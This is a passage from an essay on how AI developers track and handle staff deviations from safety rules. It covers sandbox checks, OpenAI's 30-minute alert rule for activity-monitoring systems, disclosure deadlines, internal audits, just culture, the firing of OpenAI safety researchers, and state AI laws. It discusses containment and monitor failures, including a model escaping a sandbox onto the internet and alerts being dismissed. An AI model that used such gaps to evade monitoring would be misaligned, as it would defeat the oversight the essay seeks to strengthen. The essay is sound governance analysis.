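If the developer repairs a tool and starts enforcing the rule in the same week, it won't know which change worked.

Abolishing a rule requires the most evidence, because once the rule is gone there are no deviations from it to count, whether or not it was useful. The developer could plant harmless faults in sandboxes that contain no model and see whether the other safeguard finds them. If it caught all 50 planted faults, its miss rate could still be as high as 6% by the 3/n calculation. That may be good enough if there is a third safeguard, but not if a miss would let a capable model onto the internet.

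A prediction should contain a number and a date. Suppose teams skipped 40% of sandbox checks before past releases. The developer adds a day to the release plan and predicts that the rate will drop to 10%. The next release will involve 15 runs, and the developer decides beforehand to count the change as a success if teams skip at most two checks. Either result would be informative. If the extra day makes no difference and each run still has a 40% chance of a skipped check, the chance of two or fewer skips is about 3%. If the prediction is right, the chance is about 82%.

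This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but a single conscientious team could account for most of the 15. People may also have complied because they knew managers were watching. The developer should repeat the count a few releases later. Even then, a lower skip rate would show only that more people do the check. To learn whether the check prevents harm, the developer would have to test it with planted faults.

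### Rules that allow no local adaptation

Some rules should not be left to a team's judgment, most clearly those where a failure would cause irreversible harm and no second barrier would prevent it. A team can safely experiment with the order of steps in a data-cleaning checklist because it can undo a mistake. But if a sandbox is the only thing keeping a capable model off the internet, the team can't safely skip checking it to find out whether the check is needed, because the first failure may cause harm that can't be undone.

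Dekker's account of the crash near Halifax is a reason for caution about strict rules, since a captain who insists on the checklist may lose time he needs. Unlike the crew of a burning aircraft, a developer can usually pause a training run. A strict rule can therefore require staff to stop whenever they can't do the check, and the company loses a night's work if the rule turns out to be wrong.

Stopping is sometimes unsafe. Suppose a rule requires two people to approve any change to a server, but a responder working alone at three in the morning needs to cut off an attacker. The rule should include an emergency procedure that lets her act immediately, records what she did and has someone review it the next day. If the developer writes this procedure in advance, the responder won't have to choose between breaking the rule and letting the attack continue.

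Staff also need a way to object to rules. An engineer who thinks a strict rule is wrong would file an objection while the run stays paused. Somebody with no responsibility for the release date would have to answer within, say, two working days and give reasons. If the objection is right, that person would change the rule for everyone, so that no team has its own version. The developer should track how long the answers take, because engineers who wait two weeks for a reply will probably stop objecting and start working around the rule.

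The list of strict rules has to be short, or people will not believe that every rule on it is essential. A developer can shorten it by designing hazards out of the system, which *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) considers better than controlling them. For example, if the launch software can't start a run until the sandbox passes its test, engineers no longer have to remember the check or resist skipping it.

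### What deviations from the 30-minute rule would show

OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring rule is close to a strict rule of this kind. Automated detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which review the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects concerning activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a top-priority alert, which concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary. A dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the system detected it, compared with the five and a half hours that passed after the alert on 19 July.

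The rule would have given on-call staff less room to let the hacking evaluation continue on 27 June, because the activity was real and they could hardly have called the alert false. But according to OpenAI, that alert came from a cybersecurity tool. If today's rule covers only alerts from the new monitoring system, responders could make the same decision again without breaking it. Staff might also disagree about whether real hacking during a hacking test counts as a false alarm. OpenAI would need to settle both questions before it could count deviations reliably.

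Suppose a developer's teams receive 200 highest-priority alerts in a year and show within 30 minutes that 150 are false. Of the other 50, they pause the activity in 35 cases and let it continue in 15. The deviation rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%, because the rule required a pause only for those 50 alerts. Dividing by all 200 would give a misleadingly low rate of 7.5%.

The 15 cases could point to several problems. If responders usually finished their investigation after 40 minutes, 30 minutes may be too short with their current tools. OpenAI could supply better tools, or make it easier to resume a paused run, without extending the time limit. If most of the cases happened at night, OpenAI may have too few people on call. If most involved large training runs close to a release, production pressure is a likely cause, though large runs may also be harder to stop safely.

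The 150 alerts that staff dismissed need checking too. A responder who doesn't want to stop an expensive run can declare the alert false in the 29th minute, and the log will show full compliance. Many dismissals just before the limit would be a warning sign, but a better test is to have a second person re-examine a sample. If that person reviewed 30 of the 150 and found three dismissed without good evidence, the best estimate for the whole group would be 15, the same as the number of visible deviations. With such a small sample, the true number could be from about three to 40.

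OpenAI could also have software pause the run by default after 30 minutes unless a responder overrides the pause under her own name. This would make deviations rarer and much easier to count. It would also cause more unnecessary pauses, so OpenAI should record how many pauses turned out to be needless and how long each one lasted. Otherwise it would not notice its staff losing patience with the rule.

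### OpenAI's deadlines for disclosure

In September OpenAI added a procedure for telling the public about its models' misbehaviour. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI will disclose cases within six business days if they are ready and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve other companies, will take longer. Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident but are overruled can take the matter to senior leaders.

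The deadlines are ambitious by the company's past standards. The earliest of the six incidents it disclosed that day had happened the previous October, about 11 months before. But the procedure covers only misbehaviour by models, so if a team skipped a check and the model behaved well, there would be nothing to disclose. Developers need to study such cases before something goes wrong.

A company can also meet every deadline and still take longer to disclose its cases. Suppose it puts eight of its first ten cases on the six-day track, but a year later puts only two of ten there and sends the rest for a longer investigation. None of its disclosures would be late, but the public would wait longer. An auditor should therefore count how many cases go on each track, and measure the delay from the day an employee first flagged the case. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI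 has a similar starting point, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the code's deadlines run from the moment the company becomes aware of an incident.

### Who checks the log

The managers who oversee the deviations should not be the only people who interpret them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that developers set up internal audit teams, as banks and listed companies already do. Such a team reports directly to the board, so a research manager can't quietly set aside its findings. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing outside checks cover AI developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks. Outside testers mostly examine what particular models can do.

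They distinguish three levels of audit. A model-level audit tests whether an evaluation measures the danger it is meant to. A system-level audit looks at logging, monitoring and access controls. A governance-level audit looks at who can approve a release or override a safeguard. Deviation logs would mostly concern systems and governance. Auditors could compare a sample of entries with what happened, check whether expired waivers were still in use and ask why managers had rejected objections.

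Gomez and colleagues expect governance audits to stay valid longest, because lines of authority change less often than models do. That may be too optimistic for companies that rewrite their safety policies every few weeks, as Anthropic did in the first half of 2026. They also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between annual audits. They discuss quarterly, continuous and ad hoc audits as alternatives, but frequent audits take time from the safety teams they are meant to help.

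An internal auditor is still an employee whose pay the company sets. Gomez and colleagues consider combining an internal chief auditor with outside specialists, which would add independence without giving every outsider access to sensitive technical information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue for rigorous third-party assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices. Outside auditors would have less to gain from a favourable finding, as long as the company could not replace them with more agreeable ones.

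### How the system could fail

If managers reward teams for low deviation rates, teams will find ways to report low rates. They may do this without lying, for example by running the sandbox check and ignoring its output. Kroll and colleagues warn of organisations that carry out risk management for its own sake, after it has lost its connection to actual risk. The developer can partly guard against this by planting faults and counting how many the teams report. If teams recorded the check as complete for 20 sandboxes, each with one planted hole, but reported only 12 of the holes, the log would show 100% compliance while the check was catching 60% of the holes. The developer should also not base bonuses or promotions on deviation rates.

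Monitoring can also lead employees to hide workarounds. Employees who expect trouble may move a quick experiment to a machine that nobody logs, so how well a developer protects people who report deviations affects the quality of its data. A developer can look for missing records by comparing sources that different people control. If the computing bill shows 430 training runs and the deviation log shows 400, 30 runs were not logged. The developer should then ask what those teams were avoiding, because if it only blocks the route they used, they will probably find another.

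If a company gradually loosens its rules, the drift is harder to detect because nobody has deviated from them. The log would therefore also have to include every new threshold, definition and exception, with the evidence that people had when they made the change. Once a year, auditors could apply the original standard to current models. For example, if the score at which a model needs a safety review has risen from 50 to 60, and four models have scored in between, the company has exempted four models from a review that it once thought necessary. It would then have to state its reasons, which may be good ones.

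Kroll and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that safety depends on the whole organisation, including its incentives and its willingness to hear bad news, and that companies too often respond to social problems with another technical tool. They consider some documentation and audit practices to be rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. They recommend creating senior safety roles and rewarding "curmudgeons", people who persistently look for what could go wrong.

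This objection has force, because OpenAI's staff had relevant information before the July breach and more records alone would not have stopped the evaluation. Someone must have the authority to act on a log and be willing to delay a release because of it. If a company's executives turn down every request that would take extra time, keeping better records of those requests will help little.

The board can still use a log to see how managers respond to deviations and objections, which is one of the few parts of a company's culture that outsiders can check. The board could count how many objections led to a change, how many waivers managers refused and how often they delayed a release because of a deviation. If staff raised 40 objections in a year and managers rejected each one within an hour, the problem would probably lie with the managers rather than the engineers.

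## Do punishment and legal duties stop people from reporting deviations?

An engineer who skips a check risks little by staying silent unless something goes wrong, but she may lose a promotion or her job if she reports it. Automatic records would show that she skipped the check, but not why or what she did instead, so the developer still needs people to be willing to explain. Evidence from aviation and hospitals suggests that people report more when they don't fear punishment. AI developers can also be fined by law for breaking their own published rules, which may make them as reluctant as their engineers to record deviations.

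### Where just culture draws the line

A just culture is a policy of punishing only recklessness, not honest error or reasonable adaptation. Reason popularized the idea in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). He thought that people hide unsafe acts if a company punishes all of them, but that a company loses its staff's respect if it punishes none and they see a colleague get away with something dangerous.

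Reason proposed a series of questions for judging an unsafe act. Did the person intend harm, or were they drunk or drugged at work? Did they knowingly break a procedure, and if so, was it available, workable, intelligible and correct? Would a colleague with similar training have done the same? Do they have a history of unsafe acts? For workarounds, the questions about the procedure matter most. If the sandbox-checking tool crashed on every large run, most of the responsibility lies with the organisation, but the team may have been reckless if the tool worked and they knew why the check mattered.

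Asking whether a colleague would have done the same works badly where discipline has declined. Once most teams skip the check, the answer is yes. That is a good reason not to single out one engineer, but it doesn't make skipping the check safe. NASA's engineers and managers would have passed the same test before the Challenger launch.

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought just culture into American hospitals, says managers should console someone who made an honest mistake, coach someone who didn't recognise a risk or wrongly believed it was justified, and punish someone who consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Most routine violations belong in the coaching group. But coaching the engineer makes no sense if she was right about the rule, because the rule's author then has more to learn than she does.

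Dekker argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that where the line between acceptable and reckless conduct falls matters less than who draws it, because the same act can look reckless or like a sensible adaptation. If an engineer skips a check, a manager who set an impossible release date has a reason to call it reckless, the engineer's teammates have a reason to call it sensible, and they all judge it knowing how the run turned out. Dekker later proposed that organisations ask who was hurt, what those people need and who should provide it. That may repair trust after an accident, but a developer must still decide whether an engineer who knowingly exposed a model to the internet should keep her access.

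### Whether protection raises reporting

The best-known evidence comes from Denmark, where air traffic controllers once risked prosecution if they reported their own mistakes. In 2001 the Danish parliament made reporting compulsory and confidential, and barred punishment of controllers who reported, with exceptions such as sabotage. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists, controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the year after. Reports of aircraft coming too close to each other rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50.

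The smaller increase is the fairer measure, because most of the additional reports concerned less serious events. It is still roughly a threefold rise, and Danish airspace is very unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a year. However, the law also made it an offence not to report, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from protecting people who reported and how much from requiring them to report.

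The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson found a similar effect without a change in the law. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, she expected the better-led units to have fewer medication errors, but they had more recorded errors. She concluded that their nurses were more willing to admit mistakes. A colleague who observed the units without knowing their error rates also judged those with more recorded errors to be more open. Eight units are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the study is a reason not to assume that the team reporting the most deviations is the least disciplined.

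Both cases are mainly about errors. People may find it harder to admit that they broke a rule on purpose, and aviation's best-known reporting system gives them less protection if the violation was deliberate.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Anyone, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can report a hazard or their own violation. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, which gives them a reason not to report their violations to it. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency therefore arranged for NASA to receive and analyse the reports.

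The first protection is confidentiality. NASA time-stamps the strip of the form that has the reporter's name and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy. It then removes other details that could identify anyone. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish people, except for reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA forwards to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

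The second protection is a waiver of penalties, which helps when the FAA learns of a violation from another source, such as a controller. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate".
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
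- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Lawyers at the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association recommend the programme to pilots partly because of this waiver. The association's article *NASA’s potentially complicating caveat* calls the waiver "a significant benefit that can keep us flying".

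The first condition excludes workarounds. Rotor & Wing International, a helicopter magazine, says a 1982 appeals court ruling, Ferguson v. NTSB, has long been the "gold standard" for interpreting this condition. An airline pilot had landed at the wrong airport, and the court held that an act is not inadvertent if it results from a purposeful choice. For example, someone who spills a cup of coffee by turning suddenly has acted inadvertently, but someone who puts the cup on the very edge of a table has not, even if he never wanted it to spill. Under this rule, an engineer who forgot the sandbox check could get the waiver, but one who wrote a careful script to replace it could not.

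A pilot who reports a deliberate short cut still benefits from confidentiality, because the FAA will not use the report. That helps if nobody else noticed the short cut. It would help much less at an AI developer that logs deviations automatically, since the employer would already know that the engineer had skipped the check. Staff who are monitored more closely therefore gain less from confidentiality and have a greater need for a waiver.

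### Protecting people who report workarounds

A developer that wanted to hear about workarounds could not deny protection to everyone who deviated deliberately. A 2014 EU aviation regulation has a narrower exclusion. It forbids employers to penalise staff because of what a safety report reveals, except for wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. A similar rule would probably protect the engineer with the replacement script, but it would not protect one who turned off the sandbox to win a bet. Because every workaround is wilful in the ordinary sense, the developer's policy should state that a deliberate deviation is not misconduct by itself. The policy could still deny protection to people who meant harm, took an obviously unreasonable risk or falsified a record.

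The FAA's ten-day limit suits single events, but a team may use the same workaround every week. One report could protect the whole team until the rule's author replied, after which the team would have to follow the reply or lose its protection. Otherwise, it could keep skipping a check indefinitely by filing new reports. The author would also need a deadline for replying, as with objections to strict rules.

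Somebody has to decide which cases were reckless. This could be a panel that includes an engineer from another team and someone who isn't responsible for the release date. If the panel members decided before learning whether the run had caused harm, the outcome couldn't influence them.

Several developers could also share an outside body that collects reports, as NASA does for aviation. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because many thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, while perhaps only five people at a company can restart a particular training run. Reports would also often contain trade secrets, so employees would need written permission to send them. Employers and employees can disagree about what employees may share, as happened at OpenAI.

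### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company accused them of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). Eight days later it repeated that they had broken clear policies. OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*) and that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

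The former employees dispute this. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that they acted "within the working norms of the time". Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of the outside groups examining the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it.
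- Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep AI models possible to monitor. He says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. The letter states that he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

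Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the fired researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. The disappearing messages don't show whether they did, because the setting protects a conversation if someone steals the phone but also destroys evidence of what people shared.

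Outsiders can't tell from the public record who is right. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI has not disclosed specific reasons and did not link the firings to the contact with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. A company might withhold such details to protect employees' privacy or secret material, but it might also do so because its reasons were weak. The former employees have an interest in presenting whatever they did as normal.

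Koch (2026) and two other critics of the firings argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. This is a contradiction only if the promise covered what they allegedly shared. Giving METR the records of an incident could be part of Korbak's job, while giving a future model's design to someone at another organisation could be a serious breach. Specific answers would help more than further statements about trust, and twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the employees had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal.

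The letter also claims that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. A research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". Even if that is true, people who don't know why their colleagues lost their jobs may avoid anything that resembles what those colleagues did. But the public evidence of fear comes mainly from the people OpenAI fired. An anonymous survey of the remaining staff, or a comparison of how many concerns they raised before and after October, would be better evidence.

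### Why enforcement can look arbitrary

OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear and the former employees' claim that they followed accepted norms could both be true. Suppose a company requires written approval before anyone sends material to an outside evaluator. Over a year, 36 of the 40 employees who send material don't ask for approval, because the evaluators need answers the same day and managers never object. If the company then dismisses three of the 36, those three did break a clear rule, but they were also following accepted practice.

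The rule can't explain why the company chose those three people and spared the other 33, so colleagues will look for another reason, such as the opinions the three hold. If the other 37 had all obtained approval, few people would wonder why the company chose those three.

The company may have had a good reason for its choice, perhaps that those three sent far more sensitive material than the others. In that case, it should tell its staff that the real offence was what the three sent, without revealing the material. If it mentions only the missing approval, the other 33 learn that they could be next, but not what to do differently. Korbak and colleagues write that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

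OpenAI had been in a similar dispute before. Riley notes that it fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, and that Aschenbrenner later said he lost his job after sharing a safety document with outside researchers. The two disputes may mean that staff still don't know what they can share, or that OpenAI has enforced the same rule consistently.

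A company that wants to revive a neglected rule can enforce it more fairly by announcing a start date. Before that date, it would remove the obstacles to compliance and overlook past deviations unless they were reckless or caused harm. The former employees asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. In a memo, the research leader "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, so both sides apparently want clearer rules.

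### What the laws and commitments require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bars them from making materially false statements about their compliance, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities or to someone inside the company who can deal with it. Large developers must give these employees a way to report anonymously.

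SB 53 does not list outside evaluators or journalists among the people to whom an employee can safely report. Its protection covers reports of serious dangers and breaches of the law, so an engineer who reports that a checking tool keeps crashing might not qualify. She would then have to rely on her employer's policy.

Two more state laws take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

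Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. They must also tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year. Under the code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is an anonymous survey finding that staff feel comfortable raising concerns.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI's president signed in late September 2026, commits its signatories to working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Koch notes that President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", so a company that breaks them faces no legal penalty under the accord itself. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies'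 internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

### Candour, vaguer rules or silence

Fines for breaking a published framework give developers a reason to publish frameworks that are hard to break. In the invented log from earlier, teams skipped the sandbox check before 120 runs. If the developer had promised that check in its framework, and a court counted each skip as a separate violation, the maximum penalty under SB 53 would be $120 million. A court would probably not go that far, but the company's lawyers might still prefer to promise "appropriate containment", because it would be hard to show that the company had broken that promise. The risk of fines may explain some of the weakened commitments that Zhu counted.

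The laws may also discourage companies from keeping records. Companies rarely have to report a skipped check that causes no harm, but a log of such skips could help a prosecutor prove that managers knew about the problem. The European code's deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that looks less carefully may have a later deadline.

Failing to report a deviation is also legally risky, because the launch software, old emails and former employees can all reveal a skipped check that the deviation log omits. A company that declares itself compliant without checking may struggle to defend that statement. Independent audits should strengthen the incentive to keep honest records, but only if auditors don't treat a short log as proof of good discipline.

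They could instead compare the log with a sample of real work. Suppose an auditor examines 50 restarts at each of two companies. At the first, teams skipped 12 checks and the log contains all 12. At the second, teams skipped five and the log contains two. The first company skipped more checks, but its managers can see all of them in the log. An auditor who reported only the logged deviations would report six times as many at the first company as at the second, which would give the first a reason to record less.

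Legislators could copy part of the FAA's approach and bar regulators from using voluntary deviation reports to impose fines, while still letting them use evidence from elsewhere. A 2005 American law similarly protects the safety analyses that hospitals send to specialised patient safety organisations, but not patients' original medical records. A law for AI developers would need the same distinction, because otherwise they could hide damaging evidence by putting it in a protected report.

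It is too early to say which effect will be strongest, because SB 53 has been in force for less than a year and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. Researchers could count the commitments in each framework that an outsider can check, then count again a year after the new laws take effect. A sharp fall would suggest that developers had responded with vaguer rules, especially if there was no similar fall at companies the laws don't cover.

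### Whether understanding a deviation excuses it

Some managers object that studying why people break rules excuses them for doing so. Norsk Industri, the Norwegian industry federation, replies that a gap between how work is imagined and how it is done does not justify breaking the rules. It advises workers to "follow the rules, and if you can't, then speak up". Managers then have to ask what makes the work difficult and whether people can follow the rule at all.

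This answer works well where people can stop work while they wait for a reply. It is less useful to a nurse whose patient needs a drug now, or to an engineer whose last three objections went unanswered. The objection is also partly right, because a team that expects an interview and no penalty may take the next rule less seriously. A developer can limit that risk by enforcing the rule once it has repaired the tool and told everyone.

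An opposite objection is that leniency protects managers who set impossible rules. If a company forgives every engineer who skips a three-hour check to meet a release date, it can keep the date and still show regulators the rule. When a run goes wrong, managers can use the written rule to blame whoever was on duty.

For this reason, a just culture has to apply to managers too. If the panel asks Reason's question about whether a procedure was workable and finds that it wasn't, it should also ask who knew this and kept the procedure. A developer could assign each forgiven deviation to the manager responsible for the rule or the schedule, with a date by which she must change one of them or explain why not. If she approved a release plan knowing that it left one hour for a three-hour check, the panel should ask whether she was reckless before it asks the same about her engineers.
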